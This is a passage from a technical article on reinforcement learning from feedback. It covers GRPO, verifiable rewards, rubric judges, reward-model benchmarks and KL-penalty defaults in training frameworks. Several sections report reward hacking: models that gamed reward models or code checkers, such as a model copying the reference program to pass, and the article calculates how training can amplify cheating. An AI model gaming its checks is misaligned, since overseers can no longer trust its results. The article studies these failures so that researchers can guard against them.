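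The correction can also affect the result, especially for rare behaviour, which is often what safety researchers are looking for. In the example above, "Maybe" could be the first word of an unusual and dangerous answer. With a cap of 2, a penalty on that word has less than a fifth of its proper effect, and if the framework ignores tokens with a ratio above 5, it has none. Two teams with the same reward but different correction settings might therefore disagree about how well training removes the behaviour.

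So a team that publishes such an experiment should report the exact versions of the sampler and the trainer, their numerical precision and the correction settings. It should also save the sampled tokens with the probabilities from both the sampler and the trainer, so that others can measure the mismatch without repeating the run. Above all, it should train several times with different seeds and report how many of the models cheated. Two of Huang and colleagues' four runs with their smallest model failed, though the runs differed only in their seed, so a single run would be weak evidence even without the mismatch.

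### What carried over from the RLHF code

OpenRLHF and verl kept the four model roles almost unchanged, and the roles also appear in other training code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes private training code in which vLLM generates the answers, a second module runs the reward and reference models, and a third applies rules such as checking a final answer.

OpenRLHF and verl also kept the connection between the reward and the rest of the loop, but made it more flexible. Sheng and colleagues point out that a program that runs code or checks a mathematical result can replace the reward model without changes to the rest of verl. In OpenRLHF, a user can supply a Python function that scores the answers, much as in trlX. But OpenRLHF's main reinforcement learning example still loads a learned reward model and sets a KL penalty of 0.01. Its example for training a reward model uses a mixture of comparison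 data whose name suggests that it includes Peking University's safety data. These examples implement a much more traditional form of RLHF than TRL's introductory GRPO example does.

Direct training on preferences carried over less well, as Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison showed. Its entry for OpenRLHF is still roughly right, since OpenRLHF's documentation now lists only DPO and two close relatives, IPO and cDPO. The 2024 paper included KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs, but the current feature list omits it, along with rejection sampling and conditional fine-tuning. The entry could mislead, though, because OpenRLHF has a separate script for training a reward model on comparisons between answers. verl's original design assumes that the user already has a reward model.

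OpenRLHF can test the policy on a separate dataset during training and keep the version with the best score, but users have to set this up, and the main example doesn't specify a dataset. If the chosen test measures only mathematics, OpenRLHF will keep the version that scores best on mathematics, even if it has become more likely to help with something dangerous.

### From NeMo-Aligner to NeMo RL

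NVIDIA went through a similar change with two separate products. NeMo-Aligner, its earlier framework, could spread very large models over many GPUs, but it split the policy the same way for sampling as for training. The version that Sheng and colleagues tested also didn't store intermediate results during sampling, so it recalculated them for every new token. Sampling took up to 81% of its time, which explains most of verl's twelvefold advantage. In April 2025, *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* still named NeMo-Aligner among the popular frameworks but described only OpenRLHF and verl as actively maintained.

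NVIDIA's successor to NeMo-Aligner is NeMo RL. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 frameworks on 18 aspects of running this kind of training, and credited a framework with an aspect if its code had a specific mechanism for it. They credited NeMo-Aligner with 8 aspects and NeMo RL with 13.

| Mechanism | NeMo-Aligner | NeMo RL |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring a run and speeding up sampling | Yes | Yes |
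| Distributed updates, keeping them stable and recovering from crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Handling differences between sampler and trainer | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring ability and choosing which version to keep | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding how much to sample and managing the stored answers | No | Yes |
| Keeping tools and test environments working | No | Yes |
| Checking answers with programs and combining rewards | No | Yes |
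| Checking whether a learned reward model is reliable | No | No |
| Looking for harmful changes in the trained model | No | No |

By this count NVIDIA dropped no features, although the comparison doesn't cover methods such as DPO. Most of the additions support training with verifiable rewards and tools. The last two rows matter most for safety, and they are empty for all 14 frameworks, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. Researchers have published ways of doing both jobs, such as scoring the same answer with several reward models and lowering the reward when they disagree. A team that wants such a check has to add it themselves.

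## What does GRPO do, and what replaced the learned reward model?

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. GRPO became popular as developers of reasoning models were also replacing the learned reward model with a program that checks answers. Neither change requires the other. DeepSeek's first GRPO run used a learned reward model, and the Allen Institute for AI used PPO when it trained Tülu 3 with answer-checking programs.

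### One group of answers

Suppose the policy writes $G$ answers to a prompt and they receive the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the prompt is a maths problem and only the first of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their sample standard deviation is 0.5. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.5 = −0.5. A critic would have to learn that this policy solves this problem about a quarter of the time. GRPO estimates this success rate from the group, which requires generating more answers.

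Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistaken steps in an answer that reaches the right result. A critic could in principle score good steps higher than bad ones, but *DeepSeekMath* points out that when only the last token receives a reward, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. DeepSeek also tried a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

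The program then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(s_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $s_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL penalty. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a good answer gains nothing more from this batch once it has become 1.2 times as likely. A token in a bad answer gets no further push once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times what it was.

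Clipping matters only when the program makes several updates from the same batch of answers. DeepSeek's 2024 run made one update per batch, which is also TRL's default, so the ratio was always 1. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the company split each large batch into 16 updates and set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first stage of reinforcement learning. A token could therefore become 11 times as likely before clipping applied, and clipping never limited how far its probability could fall.

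The 2024 run trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school problems of GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. It also improved on a Chinese maths test for which it had no reinforcement learning data. The paper gives most of its training settings, but Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which gives TRL settings for reproducing published methods, describes them as unspecified and substitutes those of DeepSeek-R1. The two sets of settings are quite different. For example, the 2024 run sampled four times as many answers per question as DeepSeek-R1.

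### Groups that teach nothing

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. All-correct groups become common as the policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers will be entirely correct.

This effect is a problem for safety training. Suppose the reward is 1 for refusing a dangerous request and 0 for helping with it. If the model helps in all 16 answers, GRPO does nothing to discourage it. If the model helps once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups contain a harmful answer to learn from. PPO has a milder version of this problem, because its critic rarely predicts the reward exactly.

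Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem with learned rewards. If a reward model scores four answers 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the advantages are again 1.5 and −0.5, so a difference that may be noise has the same effect as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, TRL records the share of answers that belong to groups where every answer received the same reward. Users can watch this number to see when the prompts have become too easy or are still too hard.

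### Two biases and several repairs

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified two ways in which GRPO's formula distorts what the policy learns. The first is that it divides by the length of each answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.5, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token contributes −0.005 in the short answer and only −0.0005 in the long one. GRPO therefore penalizes wrong answers less per token when they are long, and rewards right answers more per token when they are short.

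DeepSeek had presented the growing length of its model's answers as a sign that it was learning to think for longer, but this bias may have contributed. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO kept producing longer answers even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. Without the two divisions, length stayed under control and wrong answers were much shorter. Outsiders can't tell how much of the growth in DeepSeek's model came from the bias, because the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a unit and doesn't divide by its length, and the training code is private.

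The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. With eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.53 if four are right and 0.35 if only one is. The division therefore increases the harder question's weight relative to the other by a factor of about 1.5. Very easy questions get the same boost. The repaired method, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions.

*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still weights questions unequally. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, a share $p$ of its answers are right and have an average advantage of $1-p$, so the question's weight is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bias. Dr. GRPO's weights follow from maximizing the average reward, which responds most to questions that the policy gets right about half the time. A developer who cares most about rare successes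 may want different weights.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the division that causes the length problem in the PPO code of TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two smaller projects as well, and reported that it predates GRPO's publication. Comparing answer lengths across old PPO runs therefore requires checking the code as well as the formula in the paper.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a more practical set of repairs. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain GRPO and got 30% on AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. They then added five changes, one at a time:

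- Ignoring answers that hit the length limit, which may be sound but unfinished, raised the score to 36%.
- Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 brought it to 38%. The old limit let a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 had no effective limit.
- A gradual penalty for long answers brought it to 41%. It starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.
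- Counting every token in a group equally, so that long answers have more influence, brought it to 42%.
- Discarding groups with equal rewards and sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones brought it to 50%.

The last change helped most, but its gain of 8 points on a 30-problem test amounts to only between two and three more problems solved. Adding the changes in a different order might also have altered how much each one appeared to help. DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but that figure leaves out the extra sampling. Its developers released the data and the code, which is built on verl. This helped outsiders, who had struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results.

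| | Original GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO | TRL's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by | Each answer's length | A constant | All tokens in the group | All tokens in the group |
| Scales by the group's spread | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Groups with equal rewards | Stay in the batch | Stay in the batch | Replaced by new ones | Stay in the batch |

TRL also offers variants that clip whole answers instead of tokens, or replace the sharp limit with a smooth one. But Hugging Face notes that TRL doesn't support the most useful of DAPO's five changes, which replaces groups whose answers all get the same reward. When vLLM generates the answers, TRL now corrects for mismatched probabilities by default, using truncated importance sampling.

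### How a program gives a reward

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Instead of asking a reward model for a score, the training program calls a function that can tell whether the answer is right. In TRL, such a function can be as short as this:

```python
def exact_answer(completions, answer, **kwargs):
    rewards = []
    for text, correct in zip(completions, answer):
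        final = text.split("Answer:")[-1].strip()
        rewards.append(1.0 if final == correct else 0.0)
    return rewards
```

TRL passes the policy's answers and the correct results from the dataset to the reward function, which returns a number for each answer. The function takes whatever follows the last "Answer:" and compares it with the correct result. If the dataset has "7" and the model writes "7.0", the reward is 0. DAPO avoided such errors by using a language model to rewrite its questions so that every answer was a whole number. The function also ignores everything before the last "Answer:", so nonsense that ends with the correct answer gets the full reward.

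The Allen Institute used about 30,000 prompts. Half were problems from GSM8K and MATH, and half were instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one earned 0, and an unfinished one lost 10. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH.

The institute still used a learned reward model in this run, as the starting point for PPO's critic, which worked better than starting from the language model. Adding the reward model's scores to the checker's made the results noisier, so the researchers used only the checker's scores.

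*DeepSeek-R1* made much greater use of program-checked rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model with no training on instructions and learned from two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for putting its reasoning between the right tags. A program judged accuracy by checking the final answer to a maths problem or running tests on code. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

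Some of the gains that other teams saw with this method came from recovering accuracy that their prompt format had taken away. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model that averaged 33.1% on five tests when given only the question. Wrapping the question in DeepSeek's prompt format lowered the average to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 40% from either starting point. If a team used the format and reported a rise of 32 points, about 25 of those points would only have restored the model's original performance.

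### Where DeepSeek kept reward models

DeepSeek said it left learned reward models out of its reasoning training because the policy tended to exploit them in long runs, and because retraining them took more computing power and complicated the process. In its 2024 work, it had updated the reward model on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% of older data. A year later, it evidently preferred a checker wherever one was available.

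But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in four stages:

| Stage | Training | Where the reward or data came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning |
| 2 | GRPO | Checking programs, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
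| 3 | Imitation | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others |
| 4 | GRPO for 1,700 steps | Checking programs, with learned reward models in the last 400 steps |

The fourth stage used two reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and scored only the final part of R1's answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning as well.

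DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training on preferences led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. In the published run, the fourth stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, from 75.6% to 92.3%. DeepSeek had created the helpfulness pairs with ArenaHard's own judging prompt, which makes this gain less convincing. Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, provides better evidence. R1 shared first place in its style-corrected ranking in January 2025.

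The safety model worked somewhat like a separate harm score, but it covered only part of the training. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and scored each answer using only that set's reward. A helpful reply to a prompt in the helpfulness set could therefore contain something dangerous without losing points. DeepSeek rated the finished model's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o from May 2024, and added an external filter to its own service. People who download the weights run the model without that filter.

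### Rubrics and model judges

A checker needs a correct answer to compare against, and most requests don't have one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used rubrics for these requests. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a language model judge decides which items an answer satisfies. *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, describes rubrics as easier to interpret than a single overall score, but notes that the judge has to run several times for each answer and that the policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

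Suppose a rubric for a question about painkillers has five equally weighted items, one of which requires that the answer not recommend an overdose. An answer that recommends an overdose but satisfies the other four items scores 0.8, while a safe answer that satisfies three items scores 0.6. If these two answers form a group, GRPO makes the dangerous one more likely. The rubric correctly marks the overdose as a failure, but adding up the items lets the other four outweigh it. If the judge needs a separate call for each item, scoring a batch of 512 answers takes 2,560 calls.

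Rubrics also reduce the number of groups in which every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing, because answers that would all fail a single test can still satisfy different numbers of rubric items. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight answers per prompt. The rubric runs could replace equal-reward groups, but the pass-or-fail run could not, because the researchers wanted to show how a pass-or-fail reward stalls and replacing those groups would have hidden it. That choice is reasonable for this purpose, but it exaggerates the advantage of rubrics over a pass-or-fail run with DAPO's repairs.

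Rubrics bring back much of what the learned reward model did, because training again depends on a neural network's output, which the policy can exploit. A researcher can at least read the rubric and see which items an answer satisfied, whereas a reward model gives only a number. But how the judge model scores answers also depends on its earlier training, which is secret for commercial models.

GRPO is useful for softer rewards like these as well as for mathematics. *BiasGRPO* (2026) compared GRPO, DPO and PPO for reducing bias in a model's answers, and GRPO reduced it most on every benchmark. GRPO also raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. DPO stopped improving early, probably because its dataset never changed.

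### How good are the reward models?

*RewardBench* (2024) gave researchers a common test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. The safety items include requests that a language model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a later benchmark that tests whether a reward model's scores reflect small changes in content without being biased by style.

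*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the first benchmark, tended to produce worse policies. The Tülu 3 team knew of similar results and did not try to tune its reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from new prompts written by people. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and their scores correlated closely with how useful they were in practice. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,865 cases on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other subjects, most with one good answer and three bad ones.

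That format explains part of the drop. If a reward model ranked the better of two answers higher 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 73% of the time, a loss of 17 points with no change in difficulty. In practice its mistakes probably overlap, so the new prompts must account for some of the difference. Even so, 73% would be poor for a reward model in a GRPO run, because the policy generates many answers to every prompt and training favours whichever ones the reward model overrates.

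The benchmark's closer link with practical usefulness matters more than its lower scores, because a small team can use it to reject a bad reward model before paying for a training run. A reward model with a good average could still be weak on safety, so a team that cares about harm should check the safety score separately.

### Who makes the comparisons now?

Models now make most of the comparisons, as in the recent DPO recipes. For *Tulu 3*, the Allen Institute collected four answers to each prompt from a range of models and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5. The highest-rated answer became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. This produced 271,409 pairs for the smaller model and 334,302 for the larger.

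The choice of judge hardly mattered in a test on 10,000 prompts. Models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3% across the benchmarks, and models trained on Llama 3.1 405B's ratings averaged 57.2%. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, so researchers can repeat the work without a commercial service.

The institute also took the prompts from existing datasets, including HelpSteer2, whose answers people had rated, and generated new answers and ratings. Models trained on the new versions did better. The answers changed as well as the ratings, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o judges better than people. One of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval, also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, which may favour models trained on data that a similar model labelled.

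GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harm. A dangerous answer could get high marks if it was accurate and followed the instructions, unless GPT-4o marked it down for reasons outside those criteria. DeepSeek also used a model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge its helpfulness pairs. The model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

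The older human datasets are still used, mostly for experiments such as the 2024 reconstruction of OpenAI's summarization work and for examples such as OpenRLHF's. Neither use adds new human judgments to a model. People now play a larger part in testing, through Chatbot Arena and the prompts in RewardBench 2. This helps catch models that people dislike, but only after training.

### Harder to game, but blind to harm

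DeepSeek and DAPO both use checkers because policies exploit learned reward models. This is clearly the right choice for maths problems with known answers. If the correct answer is 7, a checker will reject 8 however the policy explains it, while a reward model might well overrate a certain style of explanation.

Code checks are easier to fool, because tests cover only some of what the programmer wanted. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast GPU programs. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the slow reference program it was supposed to replace, and the checker accepted it. A stronger model and stricter checks helped. GRPO can make cheating worse because it gives rare successes a larger advantage. If one answer in 16 passes by cheating and the other 15 fail, the cheating answer gets an advantage of 3.75. If eight of the 16 had passed honestly, each would have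 got 0.97. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat on simple tasks also cheated on harder ones.

Even a perfect checker measures only whether the task is done. After Tülu 3's training on verifiable rewards, the smaller model's average on six safety tests fell from 87.2% to 85.5%, and the larger model's fell from 89.0% to 88.3%. The drops are small, they come from one final model of each size, and both models still scored much higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 equivalents. But the reward did not discourage the decline, and a longer run might have lowered the scores further.

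So verifiable rewards make one kind of failure less likely, but only the rest of the training can address another. They are a safer choice than a learned reward model for arithmetic, but for a request that could hurt someone, a flawed reward model trained on examples of harm is better than a checker that can't detect it.

Developers can combine the two. TRL accepts several reward functions and adds up their scores, using weights that the user can set. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a harmful one loses 0.5, a correct but harmful answer still scores higher than a harmless wrong one. A user could instead write a single function that gives 0 to anything a safety model flags, even if it is correct. Harmful answers then gain nothing from being correct, provided the safety model catches them. But if it flags every answer in a group, all the rewards are equal and the model again learns nothing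 from that group.

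## What happened to the penalty for drifting from the original model?

OpenAI's 2019 code subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, and a controller could change the penalty's strength during a run. DPO kept only the penalty's coefficient, beta, as a fixed number in a loss that doesn't require generating new answers.

GRPO went back to training on freshly generated answers, but DeepSeek moved the penalty from the reward to the loss so that it wouldn't affect the comparison between answers in a group. In PPO code, the penalty lowers an answer's score, and the program then makes low-scoring answers less likely. In GRPO code, the program differentiates the penalty itself and moves the weights in the direction that seems to reduce it. With one common formula for the penalty, differentiating it reduces the wrong quantity, and with another it reduces nothing.

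### Two estimates of one distance

No program can add up the KL divergence over every possible answer, so the code estimates it from the tokens the policy has written. If $\pi$ is the policy's probability for a token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's and $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, the two usual estimates are

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \log q$$

Suppose the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25. Then $q$ is 0.5, $k_1$ is 0.693 and $k_3$ is 0.193. If the only other token is "No", the policy gives it 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.75, so $k_1$ is −0.405 and $k_3$ is 0.095. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, both estimates equal the true divergence, 0.144. But $k_3$ is never negative and varies less from token to token, so its average over a small batch is steadier. The code for GRPO uses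 $k_3$.

### Why the gradient goes wrong

The true divergence depends on the policy both through the probabilities in the formula and through which tokens the policy tends to generate. A program that differentiates an estimate of the divergence in the loss treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so the gradient omits the second effect.

For $k_1$, the reference model's probability is a constant, which leaves $\nabla\log\pi(a)$ for each token $a$. On fresh samples the average is

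$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A run with $k_1$ in the loss therefore has no penalty on average, whatever the value of beta. It only has extra noise.

For $k_3$, the $-\log q$ part again averages to zero. The gradient of $q$ is $-q\,\nabla\log\pi$, so what remains is

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)}\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

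The penalty was supposed to reduce $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the two models the other way round. (Researchers disagree about which of the two to call the "reverse" divergence, so it is safest to check the formula.)

The order matters for safety. The intended divergence is large when the policy often writes something that the reference model would almost never write, while the swapped one is large when the policy stops writing things that the reference model often writes. Suppose the reference model would cheat on a task once in a million attempts, cheating earns 1 point, everything else earns 0, and beta is 0.1. The best policy then cheats 2.2% of the time under the intended penalty and 90% of the time under the swapped one. This calculation treats the whole answer as a single choice, and a real policy would first have to find the cheat by chance. The example still shows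 that the swapped penalty gives little protection against behaviour that is extremely rare in the reference model. With a beta of 0.001, which DeepSeek used for R1, the best policy would cheat at least 99.9% of the time under either penalty.

### Finding the error and fixing it

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived both results and listed TRL, the Allen Institute's Open Instruct and the published pseudocode for GRPO among the places where the problem occurs. They also showed that $k_3$ restrains the policy only by accident. Its $q - 1$ term averages to zero and is there to make the estimate less noisy. Doubling that term would double the pull on the policy and removing it would remove the pull, but neither change would affect the average estimate.

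Tang and Munos tried to move a policy toward a target with each gradient in a simulation with 100 possible answers. With $k_1$ in the loss, the policy moved further from the target, and with $k_3$ it approached more slowly than with the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths problems, with a reward for matching the right answer and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. $k_3$ and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at the same distance from the reference model. They suggest that this is because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two divergences are nearly equal.

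To test a case where the two models were far apart, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but $k_3$ reduced it only a little. They suspected that long reinforcement learning runs might also show a difference, but did not test one.

There are at least three ways to get the right gradient for each token. One is to put $k_1$ back in the reward, as OpenAI did. Another is to put $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}k_1^2$ in the loss, which is a slightly wrong estimate of the distance but has the gradient $k_1\nabla\log\pi$, as required. The third keeps $k_3$ in the loss and multiplies it by $s$, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. On a fresh answer $s$ equals 1, but it still has a gradient:

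$$\nabla(s\,k_3) = k_3\,\nabla\log\pi + (1-q)\,\nabla\log\pi = k_1\,\nabla\log\pi$$

DeepSeek used this correction for its V3.2 model. In June 2026, TRL offered it as an option that was off by default. By October, TRL applied it whenever a user turned the penalty on, according to *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026).

Pan found that a NeMo RL developer implemented Tang and Munos's version of the corrected gradient in June 2025, the month their paper appeared, but withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a fix to the penalty code made the corrected gradient standard for every run with a penalty. The developer's first result isn't surprising, since Tang and Munos had also found no clear difference at short distances from the original model. But testing whether scores improve can't show whether the penalty works as a safeguard, because a run with a broken penalty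 may score as well as one with a working penalty.

### All four combinations

The error can also go the other way, when someone uses $k_3$ in the reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in the reward or the loss, at four values of beta from 0.05 to 1. The table below shows their results next to the average pull on the score of "Yes" in the earlier example, where the reference model's probability of "Yes" is 0.25. A positive number means the policy is pulled back towards the reference model.

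| Estimate and place | Pull when the policy is at 0.5 | Pull when the policy is at 0.99 | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.275 | 0.056 | Stable, with the best scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.25 | 0.74 | Stable, with lower scores |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.025 | −0.68 | Partial or complete collapse |

At 0.5, the two stable versions pull the policy toward the original model about equally hard. With $k_3$ in the reward, the pull is too weak at first and then changes sign, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the original model. This probably explains the collapses, at least in part.

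At a beta of 0.05, using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss raised Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on maths tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's scores rose by 16% and 4%. These gains are relative, so a 6% gain takes a score of 50 to 53. Shah and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gains, but their comparison is still a good reason to return to OpenAI's original arrangement, which works better and behaves as documented.

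### The defaults now

Many users train without the penalty. In version 0.14 of Hugging Face's TRL, the default for beta, the penalty's coefficient, was 0.04 for GRPO, and TRL reported the KL divergence in every run. The default is now 0. At that setting TRL doesn't load a reference model, which saves memory and time.

Hugging Face justifies the change by saying that several recent studies found the penalty inessential for GRPO, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero as an example. It also cites *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *DAPO* to show that omitting the penalty has become common practice. All three trained models to reason, using rewards from programs that check answers, though Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO rather than GRPO. Their results support the default for TRL's introductory example, which also checks answers. But TRL's GRPO code also accepts a learned reward model, and beta stays at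 0 if a user switches to one. The result is a learned reward with no penalty, the combination that produced nonsense for Ziegler and colleagues in 2019.

TRL also offers RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, and there the penalty is on by default. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation gives a default beta of 0.05 and subtracts the penalty from the reward, using $k_1$, although its first example uses the same answer-checking reward as the GRPO example. With that setting, an answer that has drifted by 20 nats loses one point, as much as a correct answer earns.

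In verl, the penalty in the loss is off by default, although verl's *Config Explanation* marks it as "True for GRPO" and suggests a coefficient of 0.001 with $k_3$. This suggested form is the one with the swapped divergence. Shah and colleagues list the two settings that put $k_1$ in the reward instead.

OpenRLHF's main example, which uses a learned reward model, has a penalty coefficient of 0.01. Another example, for a reasoning model that writes up to 64,000 tokens, puts $k_2$ in the loss, which has the right gradient, but its coefficient is 0.00001, so the penalty for a drift of 1,000 nats would be a hundredth of a point. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* also lists a KL "target" and "horizon", the names of the settings for OpenAI's 2019 controller, so that controller still seems to be available as an option.

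| Code | Penalty | Form |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO, version 0.14 | 0.04 by default | $k_3$ in the loss |
| TRL, GRPO, 2026 | 0 by default | Corrected $k_3$ in the loss, if turned on |
| TRL, RLOO | 0.05 by default | $k_1$ in the reward |
| Unsloth | 0 by default | No reference model loaded |
| verl | Off in the loss by default; 0.001 suggested for GRPO | $k_3$ in the loss |
| OpenRLHF, main example | 0.01 | Not specified here |
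| OpenRLHF, reasoning example | 0.00001 | $k_2$ in the loss |

Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* gives the same default as TRL, on which Unsloth is built. PRIME-RL seems to have gone further and removed the penalty from its loss, according to Shah and colleagues.

The developers of very large models are moving the same way, but less uniformly. Pan read 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026, and found that four describe removing the KL term. Some of the other nine give few details of training, so their developers may have removed it too.

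Even when a run uses a penalty, it may not measure drift from the original model, because the reference model can change during training. TRL has an option, off by default, that updates the reference model every 512 steps by mixing in 60% of the current policy. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes, but the policy can still drift very far from the original model over 10,400 steps.

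### What the penalty protected

The best early evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimised policies against those. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the large model's score rose and then fell, much as people's ratings had in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment.

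Adding a KL penalty raised a policy's score from the small reward model at a given distance from the original model, but not its score from the large one. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a team loses little by dropping the penalty, provided it still measures the distance and stops in time. Without that measurement, it would not know when to stop. Runs can also break down with the penalty on, as two of Huang and colleagues' did.

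There is less reason for a penalty when a program checks the final answer against the correct one, because the check works equally well however far the text has drifted. In Shah and colleagues' maths experiments, raising beta lowered the scores, including those on the science tests. A stronger penalty therefore did not preserve knowledge outside the training task, which is one of the usual reasons for using it. When they trained a third model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run with no penalty did best.

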